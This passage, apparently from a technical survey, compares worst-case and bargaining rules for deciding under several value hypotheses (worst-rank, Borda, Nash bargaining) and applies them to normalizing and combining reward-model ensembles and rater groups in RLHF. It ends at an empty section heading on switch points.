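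*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weighted sum with a smooth Chebyshev formula on a simulated running robot with two objectives. The Chebyshev formula produced a lower utility score (6,330 versus 7,690) and a lower hypervolume (100 million versus 124 million). This is weak evidence about worst-case rules because the formula applies to the reward at each step instead of the total return, and as printed it gives the most weight to the objective furthest ahead of its reference value.

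These agents also have to estimate the scale while they learn. *GraphAllocBench* uses a moving estimate of the ideal point. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) normalizes each return by the lowest and highest returns observed during training. An untrained agent often does very badly, so its worst early return can set the bottom of the range for the rest of training, even if no Pareto-optimal policy would do as badly. This distorts the scale in the same way as F.

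## Using rankings or bargaining when no common scale is accepted

Normalizing by the range assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally under every hypothesis. An agent may see no reason to accept this, or may answer to people who can't agree on any common scale. It still knows how each hypothesis ranks the options, and often how each ranks gambles. Several rules use only this information, but most of them introduce their own comparison between hypotheses.

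### Options that are worse under every hypothesis

If every hypothesis ranks one option below another, the agent can discard the lower one without comparing anything across hypotheses. MacAskill and colleagues rely on a similar intuition that there is an important objection to an option if every theory the agent takes seriously deems it wrong and permits an alternative. In the running example, this test removes the disaster F, worth −300 under U1 and 3 under U2, but none of the original five options.

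How many options survive depends on how far the hypotheses agree. Suppose two hypotheses rank 100 options in unrelated orders. The option in kth place under the first survives only if the second ranks it above all k − 1 options that the first places higher, which has probability 1/k. The average number of survivors is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5. With three unrelated hypotheses, the average is about 14. If two hypotheses rank the options in opposite orders, as U1 and U2 do, all 100 survive.

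An agent that can randomize can also discard C, because some lotteries between B and D are better than C under both hypotheses. This requires knowing how gambles rank under each hypothesis, but still not how the two scales compare.

### Maximin on ranks

To choose among the remaining options, an agent could replace each option's value with its rank and then apply maximin. *A Characterization of the Maximin Rule in the Context of Voting* (Congar and Merlin, 2009) studies this *worst-rank rule* for elections. It counts ranks from the bottom, so the last option has rank 1. The table also includes two rules discussed below.

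| Option | Rank, U1 | Rank, U2 | Worst rank | Borda score, U1 | Borda score, U2 | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | **350** |
| C | 3 | 3 | **3** | 0 | 0 | 270 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 240 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 0 |

The rule picks C, which is third under both hypotheses. *Fallback bargaining*, which Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour described in 2001, also picks C. De Clippel and Eliaz (2009) set out the procedure in *Reason-Based Choice*. Each side first accepts only its favourite option. If the sides have no option in common, each also accepts its second choice, then its third, until they do. Here U1 accepts A, then B, then C, while U2 accepts E, then D, then C. Congar and Merlin later noted in *A characterization of the maximin rule in the context of voting* that the two rules are equivalent.

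Congar and Merlin prove that, with four or more options, the worst-rank rule is the only one that satisfies five axioms. With hypotheses in the place of voters, they are:

- **Neutrality.** Renaming the options doesn't affect how the rule treats them.
- **Duplication.** Adding a hypothesis with the same ranking as one already on the list changes nothing.
- **Top invariance.** Rearranging the options that a hypothesis places above x doesn't change how x compares with any other option.
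- **Unanimity.** If every hypothesis ranks x above y, so does the rule.
- **Weak separability.** If two separate lists of hypotheses lead to the same verdict on x and y, so does the combined list.

Duplication expresses complete ignorance, since it gives no weight to the number or total probability of the hypotheses that support a ranking. Top invariance makes this a worst-case rule. A rule that orders options by their best rank instead of their worst satisfies the other four axioms but violates top invariance.

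The rule offers a guarantee, but only about ranks. Striking out the bottom t options under each of m hypotheses removes at most mt options. So if there are more than mt options, the rule always picks one that is outside the bottom t under every hypothesis. With five options and two hypotheses, the choice is never in the bottom two under either hypothesis. With four hypotheses, it is never last under any of them, and with five hypotheses, there may be no guarantee.

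### Third place is not a neutral unit

The worst-rank rule still compares values across hypotheses, because it treats third place under U1 as exactly as good as third place under U2, which neither hypothesis implies. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "multimatum"*, say that any theory of compromise between two people has to compare their utilities. They propose to measure an option's value to a person by the share of all options that are no better for that person, and then to apply maximin.

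In their example, Julius Caesar and his co-consul Bibulus must agree on a policy x between 0 and 1. Caesar's utility is 1 − x and Bibulus's is √x. Applying maximin to these utilities selects a policy of about 0.38. But the share of policies that each man considers no better than x is 1 − x for Caesar and x for Bibulus, and applying maximin to these shares selects 0.5.

The shares depend on how we weight the policies. If we spread the weight evenly over √x instead of x, the compromise moves to 0.25. Echenique and Núñez take the weighting as given and use the same one for both people. This does create a common scale, but one that comes from the weighting and not from what either person wants. (Sprumont's alternative to the 0–1 scale, which counts the lotteries a person doesn't prefer to an option, is similar.)

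They also describe a negotiation that reaches the compromise without an arbitrator who knows the two sides' preferences. Caesar offers a set of policies. Bibulus either picks one or replies with a final set at least as large, from which Caesar must pick. If Caesar offers only the lowest 40 per cent of policies, Bibulus does better by replying with the highest 40 per cent, which leaves Caesar with 0.6. If Caesar offers the lowest half, Bibulus can't improve on 0.5 by refusing. The negotiation could help when two teams supply the hypotheses and might exaggerate their values, but the result covers only two parties.

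Using ranks also discards how much the options differ in value under each hypothesis. Suppose B were worth 99 under U1 and 5.9 under U2, and C were worth 31 and 6. The ranks would be the same, so the rule would still select C, even though moving from B to C loses 68 per cent of U1's range and gains 1 per cent of U2's.

When two hypotheses rank the options in opposite orders, the worst-rank rule picks the middle option, so anyone who can add options can change the choice. If we add two options close to E, worth 1 and 2 under U1 and 9.9 and 9.8 under U2, the rule picks D. Adding two options close to A instead would make it pick B. Giving similar options a shared weight prevents this, but someone has to choose the weights.

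Adding an option that would not be chosen can still change the result. If only A and D are available, each is last under one hypothesis and they tie. Adding F breaks the tie in favour of D, because D ranks above F under both hypotheses while A ranks below F under U2. De Clippel and Eliaz adopt the rule partly for this behaviour, because they want to explain the *attraction effect*, in which shoppers become more likely to choose a product when a clearly inferior version of it appears beside it. Economists usually consider this effect irrational, so a rule that reproduces it may be a poor guide for an agent even if it describes shoppers well.

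### The Borda rule

MacAskill and colleagues use ranks differently. Under the *Borda rule*, an option's score under a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. The agent weights these scores by its credence in each theory (the probability it gives the theory) and adds them up.

They illustrate the rule with Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot if he is acquitted. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit, and takes three theories seriously:

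- With credence 0.35, convicting is best, then a retrial, then acquitting.
- With credence 0.34, a retrial is best, then acquitting, then convicting.
- With credence 0.31, acquitting is best, then a retrial, then convicting.

Convicting is the option most likely to be best. But Julia is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and MacAskill and colleagues think this should count for more. A retrial has the highest Borda score, at 0.68, compared with −0.08 for acquitting and −0.6 for convicting. The worst-rank rule also selects a retrial.

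They reject rules based on majorities between pairs of options, because these can respond perversely to evidence. In one case, a military commander raises her credence in a theory that ranks option D above option B, and a standard majority rule then switches its recommendation from D to B. The Borda rule avoids this problem. To distinguish it from other scoring rules that also avoid the problem, they add an axiom called *cancellation*, which requires that all the options tie if, for every pair of options, each is equally likely to be the better one.

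Cancellation explains why all five options tie in the running example when U1 and U2 are equally probable. De Clippel and Eliaz point out that, with two equally weighted rankings, the Borda rule selects every option whenever no option is worse than another under both. MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that the middle option should win in such cases. They reply that favouring it would be a kind of risk aversion, and that an agent who should be risk-neutral when it can calculate expected value should be risk-neutral here too. Someone who already favours a worst-case rule has rejected risk neutrality, and so has little reason to accept cancellation.

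The Borda rule averages ranks. It never chooses an option if some other option ranks higher under every hypothesis, but it gives no other worst-case guarantee. If U1 is even slightly more probable than U2, the rule selects A, the worst option under U2.

The Borda rule is also sensitive to how we count options. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, an agent can do nothing as a trolley heads towards five people, flick a switch, or push a large man onto the track. Utilitarianism, with credence 0.4, ranks flicking first, then pushing. Two Kantian theories, with credence 0.3 each, rank doing nothing first. Flicking the switch wins by 0.5 to 0.4. If the agent can flick the switch either left or right, and we count these as two options, doing nothing wins by 0.6 to 0.5. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by dividing an option's weight among its variants, as with variance normalization.

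They recommend the Borda rule only for theories that give rankings and nothing more. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 0 under one theory and 0, 90 and 100 under another. The second option is nearly as good as the best one under both theories, but with equal credences the Borda rule ties all three.

### My Favourite Theory

The simplest way to avoid comparison is to follow the most probable theory. This rule, Gustafsson and Torpman's *My Favourite Theory*, requires no ranks, units or zero points from the other theories.

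Acting on the favourite theory requires a way to count theories. In the trolley case, the favourite theory is utilitarianism, with credence 0.4, so the agent flicks the switch. If we count the two Kantian theories as versions of one theory, its credence is 0.6 and the agent does nothing. The worst-rank rule doesn't have this problem, because it satisfies the duplication axiom.

My Favourite Theory also ignores stakes, even when the agent has 49 per cent credence in a theory that implies the favourite's choice is a disaster. In the running example it selects A or E, each of which is the worst option under the rejected hypothesis. It therefore provides no worst-case guarantee, and an agent without probabilities can't use it. Gustafsson also argues that it can require a plan that is worse in expectation under every theory.

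### When some theories give only rankings, or less

Ranks have the clear advantage that they can be used with theories that don't supply utilities. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that, for Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger.

Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, argues that theories vary much more in structure. An extreme libertarian theory might only sort actions into permissible and impermissible. Other theories allow infinite values, or have several dimensions of value with strict priority between them. Tarsney calls this the problem of structural diversity and considers three responses: adding structure to the theories that have less, stripping every theory down to the structure they all share, or combining theories in stages. He finds serious drawbacks in all three and tentatively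 defends the last as the least bad.

The worst-rank rule takes the second course by reducing U1 and U2 to rankings. But Tarsney thinks all theories may share only the division into permissible and impermissible options. If we keep only that division, U1 permits only A and U2 permits only E, and the agent no longer knows that B, C and D lie between A and E.

Theories with only two levels also create ties, so the worst-rank rule needs a convention for ranking tied options. Suppose a third hypothesis forbids C, D and E and permits A and B. If an option's rank is the number of options strictly below it, every forbidden option has a rank of 0 and the rule selects B. If its rank is the number of options no better than it, including itself, every forbidden option has a rank of 3 and the rule selects C. The convention determines whether a prohibition acts as a veto. Congar and Merlin's theorem covers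 only rankings without ties, and they describe extending it to ties as difficult.

### Nash bargaining

An agent whose hypotheses all have utility functions can keep the information that ranks discard. The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, needs a zero point zᵢ for each hypothesis but no common unit. In the version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply to moral theories, the agent considers only options at least as good as the zero point under every hypothesis and maximizes the product

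Πᵢ (Uᵢ(x) − zᵢ)^pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the agent's credence in hypothesis i. An agent without probabilities can give every hypothesis the same exponent.

If the worst of the five options has value zero under each hypothesis and the exponents are equal, we can compare the options by multiplying each one's two values. B has the highest product, 70 × 5 = 350. Multiplying U2 by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so B's is still the highest.

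The rule still has an exchange rate, but for proportions instead of points. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing

Σᵢ pᵢ log (Uᵢ(x) − zᵢ),

so with equal credences, doubling the gain under one hypothesis exactly makes up for halving it under another. Moving from B to C multiplies the gain under U1 by 0.64 and the gain under U2 by 1.2. Since 0.64 × 1.2 is less than 1, the agent stays with B. If the zero point stays fixed, removing an option that the agent wouldn't have chosen never changes the choice. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution replaces this property with monotonicity.

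### What happens if the theories disagree

In a real negotiation, the zero point is what each side gets if talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so it is not obvious what would happen without agreement. They suggest several candidates for the zero point, including the worst available value under each theory, what a random dictator would achieve, and doing nothing. The table applies some of these to the running example with equal exponents.

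| Zero point | Value under U1 and U2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of the Pareto-optimal options | 0 and 0 | B |
| Random dictator | 50 and 5 | B (the only option not below zero under either) |
| Status quo N | 20 and 3 | B |
| Status quo C | 45 and 6 | C |
| Worst of all options, with F available | −300 and 0 | E |

The last row shows how a bad zero point can leave a hypothesis with almost no influence on the choice. With F's value as the zero, every other option is a large gain under U1, so the differences between those options hardly affect the product, and U2 determines the choice. F had a smaller effect under range normalization, moving the choice only to D.

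Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe the same danger with a philanthropist, Abdullah, who is unsure whether animals matter morally. He can fund cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism, or the eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans. These are worth 10, 20 and 15 if animals matter, and 10, 0 and 9 if they don't. Suppose he gives the two views equal credence, sets the zero for each view at its lowest value, and multiplies each option's two resulting values. Eradication then wins with a product of 45, against 0 for each of the others. Now add a fourth option, painful experiments on rats, worth −50 if animals matter and 0 if they don't. If the zero moves to the new minimum, cash transfers beat eradication by 600 to 585. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer a zero that depends only on the Pareto-optimal options.

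### What Nash bargaining guarantees

As with maximin over gains from a baseline, the agent never ends up below the zero point under any hypothesis. If it can randomize, its gain under each hypothesis i is also at least a share pᵢ of the best gain it could get from any option that isn't below zero under any hypothesis. To see why, let gᵢ be the gain under hypothesis i from the chosen lottery and hᵢ the gain from any such option. Shifting a tiny probability ε towards that option changes the sum of logarithms by about ε(Σpᵢhᵢ/gᵢ − 1). This can't be positive if the original choice was optimal, so Σpᵢhᵢ/gᵢ is at most 1, and gᵢ is at least pᵢhᵢ.

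With two equally weighted hypotheses and the worst values set to zero, Nash bargaining secures at least half of the range under each hypothesis, which is the most that any rule can guarantee when one hypothesis reverses the other. In the running example, it selects B with probability 23/24 and D otherwise, which secures 68 per cent of the range under U1 and 51 per cent under U2. Minimax regret after range normalization does better in the worst case, securing 59 per cent under each. With ten equally weighted hypotheses, the Nash guarantee falls to a tenth of the range.

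A theory can decide the outcome even when the agent has little credence in it. Suppose the agent has 99 per cent credence in a theory that ranks option A above option B, and 1 per cent in a theory that ranks B above A. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula can select B outright if, on the first theory's utility scale, B is more than 99 times as far above the zero point as A is above B.

### Deciding one thing at a time

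Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection concerns Jenny, an agent who has equal credence in two theories and faces two separate choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people.

| Plan | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
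| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless support | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless support | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers both choices together, Nash bargaining selects the second plan, which gives each theory what it cares about most. If she considers them separately, she tosses a fair coin for each, because the theories disagree about each one. Her expected value is then 0 under both theories instead of 9. Nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once, so the result depends on which choices the agent groups into a single decision.

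They also question the kind of caution Nash bargaining provides. In one example, James is unsure whether to give his budget to poverty relief or animal welfare. If value is proportional to money under both theories, Nash bargaining recommends splitting the budget according to his credences. It rates a weighted coin toss for the whole sum just as highly, because the toss has the same expected value under each theory. People who want to split their donations would probably not accept the coin toss. Maximin and minimax regret also rate the two options equally when they use expected values, so this objection gives no reason to prefer them to Nash bargaining.

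Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that Nash bargaining is inferior to at least one way of maximizing expected value, such as first normalizing each theory by its spread over the Pareto-optimal options. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explores a different version of bargaining. Each theory's representative receives a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in that theory, and can then bargain with the others. A natural zero point would be what each representative could achieve alone with its share. This version suits James, who has money to divide, better than the agent who has to pick one of five options.

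## Applying worst-case rules to learned reward models

Developers of language models usually train a *reward model* rather than start from a utility function. They show raters two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the reward model to give higher scores to the responses raters choose. They then train the language model to earn high scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reward models are imperfect and raters disagree, so some researchers train several reward models and maximize the lowest score. Each reward model is then a value hypothesis whose zero point and unit come from how it was fitted.

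### Fitting scores to choices

Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry formula*. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y₂ to y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred to it. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

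Now add a number C(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. The difference between two scores becomes

[r(x, y₂) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₁) + C(x)] = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁),

so every choice is exactly as probable as before. The raters' choices therefore can't determine C(x), which may differ between prompts and between reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the minimum or median of several models' scores meaningless.

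Suppose one reward model gives two responses the scores 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 1. The responses' lowest scores are 0 and 1, so maximin selects the second response. If we add 3 to both of the second model's scores, they become 3 and 4. The responses' lowest scores are now 2 and 1, so maximin selects the first response, even though the second model predicts the same choices as before.

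Averaging the models' scores avoids the problem, because adding 3 to one model's scores raises both responses' averages by 1.5. If we also penalize disagreement between the models, the shift can still change which response ranks higher. For example, if we subtract half the variance from the average, the two responses score 0.5 and 1 before the shift, and about 2.4 and 1.4 after it.

The constant is free because the reward model is trained on comparisons. If raters instead label single responses, for instance as factually correct or not, each score corresponds to the probability of a positive label, so adding a constant would change that probability.

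### What the unit measures

The Bradley–Terry formula fixes a unit, since doubling every score would change the predicted probabilities. If raters prefer one response with probability p, the difference in scores is log(p/(1 − p)). Score differences therefore measure how consistently people choose, which may not match how much they care. If 99 per cent of a group prefer one of two fonts, the difference is 4.6, but if a group splits 60 to 40 over whether a response is dangerous, it is only 0.4.

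Carelessness also shrinks the fitted differences in reward. Suppose two groups have equally strong and unanimous preferences, but one group presses the wrong button a quarter of the time and the other only 1 per cent of the time. The fitted difference is 1.1 for the first group and 4.6 for the second, so minimax regret gives the careful group about four times as much weight.

Raters often judge each pair only once. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that one response can then appear to always win, and the formula fits such data best with an infinite difference in scores. The size of the fitted difference then depends partly on how long training lasts and how strongly it penalizes large scores.

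*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason not to treat these scores as utilities. Suppose one response beats a good reference response 99 per cent of the time and a second beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. A person would see little difference between them, but the second scores 2.3 points higher. Because of this gap, training with a typical objective multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten.

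### Ways to align the scores

Suppose we add a third response to the example, so that the scores are 2, 1 and 0 under the first model and 0, 1 and 4 under the second. The table shows each response's lowest score after different adjustments.

| Adjustment | First response | Second response | Third response | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second |
| 3 added to the second model | 2 | 1 | 0 | First |
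| Third response set to 0 | −4 | −3 | 0 | Third |
| Average set to 0 | −1.67 | −0.67 | −1 | Second |
| Average set to 0, then divided by the standard deviation | −0.98 | −0.39 | −1.22 | Second |
| Best response set to 0 | −4 | −3 | −2 | Third |
| Best response set to 0, then divided by the standard deviation | −2.35 | −1.76 | −2.45 | Second |

Each of the last five adjustments removes the arbitrary constant, but they don't all lead to the same choice. Setting a reference response's reward to 0 favours that response, as with any baseline.

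Eisenstein and colleagues keep each reward model's average score close to 0 by adding a small penalty during training on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair of responses. The penalty pushes the two scores towards opposite sides of 0. This sets each model's additive constant by treating a typical pair of responses as equally good under every model.

Setting the best response to 0, which turns maximin into minimax regret, keeps the Bradley–Terry unit. Dividing by the standard deviation replaces that unit.

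Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response and then transform the result:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)).

The transformed score is the logarithm of the probability that a rater prefers y to the reference. It rises steeply below the reference and levels off above it, so improving a poor response counts for more than improving a good one. If raters judge each property of a response independently, the sum of the transformed scores is the log probability that the response beats the reference on every property.

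For example, suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness. Another has a 45 per cent chance on helpfulness and a 99 per cent chance on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the first has an 81 per cent chance of winning on both properties and the second has only a 45 per cent chance.

For maximin on a single prompt, the transformation doesn't change which response is chosen after the subtraction, because it applies the same increasing function to every model's centred scores. It can change the choice if we average scores over many prompts before taking the minimum, because it limits how far very good responses to some prompts can make up for bad responses to others.

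Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They compared the sum of the transformed scores with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. They used a separate, larger reward model to check whether each response was better than the original model's median response on both properties. The transformed scores did substantially better, both when used to train the model and when used to pick the highest-scoring of up to 191 responses.

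They also measured the two steps separately, for helpfulness only. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected with one reward model, because subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change which responses are best. Transforming the scores without subtracting a reference gave worse results than raw scores. A score of 0 has no fixed meaning, so the transformation levelled off at an arbitrary point. These tests show that the reference matters for a sum of transformed scores, but they didn't include a minimum.

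### Ensembles trained on the same choices

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that estimate the same preferences. Its members usually learn from the same choices, so their units should be similar. The main problem is that each model's rewards can include a different additive constant.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether ensembles prevent a language model from exploiting one reward model's errors. Their true standard was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, which they used to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, and compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the minimum, and the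 average minus a multiple of the variance.

In one test, the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With the reversed labels, all three methods improved the true score by up to about 75 per cent compared with a single reward model. The average eventually began to favour responses with lower true scores, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. When the researchers trained the language model instead, these two methods reduced the problem, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model eliminated it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

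The advantage of the minimum over the average varied. With reward models of 44 million parameters and reversed labels, best-of-12,500 responses chosen by the minimum beat those chosen by single reward models 58.3 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent for responses chosen by the average. When the researchers used reward models of 7 million parameters to train the language model, the figures were 57.9 per cent for the minimum and 50.8 per cent for the average.

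Coste and colleagues don't mention normalizing the scores and didn't test its effect. Their ensembles may have worked without it because the members started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data, which probably kept their constants similar. If one member's constant had been far below the others', the minimum would always have been that member's score, and the ensemble would have provided no protection against that member's errors.

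Eisenstein and colleagues used human choices and more varied ensembles. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, and trained five reward models from each pretrained copy. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on new data like the training data. But when two models from different pretrained copies each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only about 40 per cent of the time. The constants can't explain this disagreement, because adding a constant to a model's rewards doesn't change how it ranks the summaries.

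The table shows how often the chosen responses beat those of the original language model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble consisted of five reward models from different pretrained copies and chose from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies.

| Task and size of reward model | Single model | Ensemble average | Ensemble minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
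| Summaries, 3 billion parameters | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million parameters | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion parameters | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

The minimum beat single models in all four cases but beat the average in only one. These models were trained with the penalty on each pair's sum, and Eisenstein and colleagues report no comparison without it, so we can't tell whether the minimum lost to the average because it is too cautious or because the penalty left some of the arbitrary constants in place.

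*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation that ensembles need by giving the members a shared base network and separate final layers. It favours taking the minimum of the members' reward estimates as simpler and better suited to reducing uncertainty.

If every reward model in an ensemble makes the same mistake, no way of combining their scores helps. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, about 8 per cent of the replies in the training data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, about half of the language model's replies were lists. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for averages. As an ensemble grows, the errors of unbiased members cancel out, but if the members share a bias, the language model converges to what that bias favours.

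### Maximin over groups of raters

Reward models for different groups of people present a harder problem, because the models represent different preferences. Even with perfect data, there may be no common scale to recover.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model fits a group less well when the group is smaller or its preferences are more distinctive. In one test with two groups, a single model predicted one group's choices with 70 per cent accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but with 42 per cent accuracy when the other group was ten times as large.

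One method sorts raters into groups by their choices and fits a reward model to each group. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average score and trains the language model to raise that score. The first test used film reviews and GPT-2, a small language model. In the simulated data, 80 per cent of raters preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

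They then used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and 60 simulated raters from two groups with different preferences. GPT-4 judged responses to 50 prompts according to each group's preferences. In one of three datasets, maximin's responses beat the original model's 57.5 per cent of the time for one group and 60 per cent for the other. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from both groups had win rates of 56 and 52 per cent. When one group was ten times as large, the single model's win rates were 55 and 45 per cent. The comparison with the single model trained on equal numbers is fairer, since maximin's raters were also evenly divided.

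Chakraborty and colleagues describe no normalization in their method, and these experiments don't measure what effect it would have. Averaging over prompts reduces each group's many constants to one, but that constant can still determine which group has the lowest score. If we add a large enough constant to every brevity score, positivity has the lowest score at every step and the method never trains for brevity. *MPO* (2025) describes the same objective as a weighted sum of rewards with the least favourable weights. In these terms, the added constant puts all the weight on positivity.

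Chakraborty and colleagues use a measure that removes the constant. Their *alignment gap* is a group's regret, meaning how far a policy falls short of the group's best policy on the group's own reward. They use it to prove that single reward models fail minorities, but their training method maximizes the lowest score instead of minimizing the largest gap. Minimizing the largest gap would solve the zero-point problem, but it would require finding each group's best policy first. The units of each group's reward would still depend on how consistently its members choose.

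Ramesh and colleagues avoid the constant without training a reward model. They build on direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the choices themselves. A response's score is a fixed multiple of the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. For each group, they calculate a *loss*, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the group's choices. They then minimize the largest loss by gradually giving more weight to groups with high losses.

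The loss also has a scale problem, because some groups' choices are harder to predict than others'. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.67 on a group that always splits 60 to 40, compared with 0.20 on one that splits 95 to 5. The first group therefore counts as the worst off even when no model could do better on it. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would correct this, but the method uses the raw losses.

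The prompts also identify the group being answered, so the language model can give different groups different responses. Ramesh and colleagues prove that a model with no limits on what it can learn would do this perfectly, and the worst-case objective would then have the same solution as the ordinary one, so the scale wouldn't matter. In practice, the scale matters because one model with limited capacity has to serve all the groups. It matters much more when every group must receive the same response.

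"Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF" tested its method on simulated data with two groups. The method reduced both the largest loss and the largest shortfall from a group's own best reward, compared with ordinary training and with training that gives small groups extra weight. The paper also trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant whose loss is the squared distance between a difference in scores and a fixed target. The worst-off country's loss and accuracy both improved.

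This experiment avoided the problem of unpredictable choices because the researchers always labelled a country's most popular answer as the winner. But this meant that an answer with a bare plurality got the same target as one with near-unanimous support. The researchers didn't test other ways of scaling the groups' losses, and they note that the method has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

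### Separate normalization in 2026

Several 2026 methods build on GDPO, which normalizes each reward over a group of responses to the same prompt and then adds the normalized rewards instead of taking their minimum.

Normalizing each reward before adding them preserves distinctions that are lost when the rewards are added first. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If we add the rewards and then normalize, the better response gets a training signal of 1 whether it earns one more reward than the other response or two more. If we normalize each reward first, it gets a signal of 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Liu and colleagues, who introduced GDPO, which normalizes each reward first, found that it preserved many more such distinctions than adding the rewards first, with or without division by the standard deviation.

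Later work applies the method to other tasks:

- *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captions, proves that adding rewards first gives two responses with the same total the same signal, however differently they trade off the rewards.
- *LightningRL* (2026) normalizes rewards for accuracy and speed separately. This substantially reduced the share of response pairs with almost equal signals.
- *Decomposer* (2026) uses it to train a model that turns musical scores into programs.
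- *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that rewards that move in opposite directions can nearly cancel when added. Dividing by the small standard deviation of their sum then magnifies noise.

The same normalization would make a minimum well defined, because subtracting the average for each prompt removes C(x). But it is a form of narrow normalization, with a new scale for every prompt. A reward model that barely distinguishes the responses would therefore influence the minimum as much as one that detects a serious fault. Calculating each model's standard deviation once, over many prompts, would preserve the difference between trivial and serious faults.

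## Testing whether the choice depends on the normalization

An agent that has compared the available scales may find several it can defend and no proof that any one is correct. This matters only if the scales lead to different choices, which the agent can check:

1. List the zero points and units that there is some reason to accept.
2. Recompute the choice under every combination.
3. Report every option that wins at least once, and the scales at which the winner changes.

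The list should come first, because someone who has already seen the results can pick the scale that favours the option they wanted.

In the five-option example, suppose the list contains the six units compared earlier, from the range to max-mean, and four zero points: the worst, average and best options under each hypothesis, and the status quo C. Depending on the unit, one U2 point counts as 8.4 to 12.1 U1 points. Maximin, which becomes minimax regret when the best options are at zero, selects C under 14 of the 24 combinations and B under the other 10. It never selects A, D or E, so the agent can drop them if it trusts the list.

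The count of 14 to 10 is not a reason to prefer C. Four of the six units are within 8 per cent of each other, so they are almost the same scale counted four times. C also wins automatically whenever it is the zero point.

Cabral and Schachner (2025), in *Addressing Methodological Sensitivity in MCDM with a Systematic Pipeline Approach*, automate this kind of check for decisions with several criteria. In their example, three ways of scaling the criteria and two scoring rules give six rankings of nine cryptocurrencies. Cardano is always eighth and XRP always ninth, while Dogecoin ranges from fourth to seventh. The winner depends only on the scaling. Under both scoring rules, Binance Coin comes first after range normalization, and Bitcoin comes first with either of the other scalings.

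Cabral and Schachner also report the correlations between the rankings, all of which are at least 0.85. Highly correlated rankings can still have different winners. One pair of their rankings with a correlation of 0.95 has the same winner, but another pair with the same correlation has different winners.

### Finding the switch points

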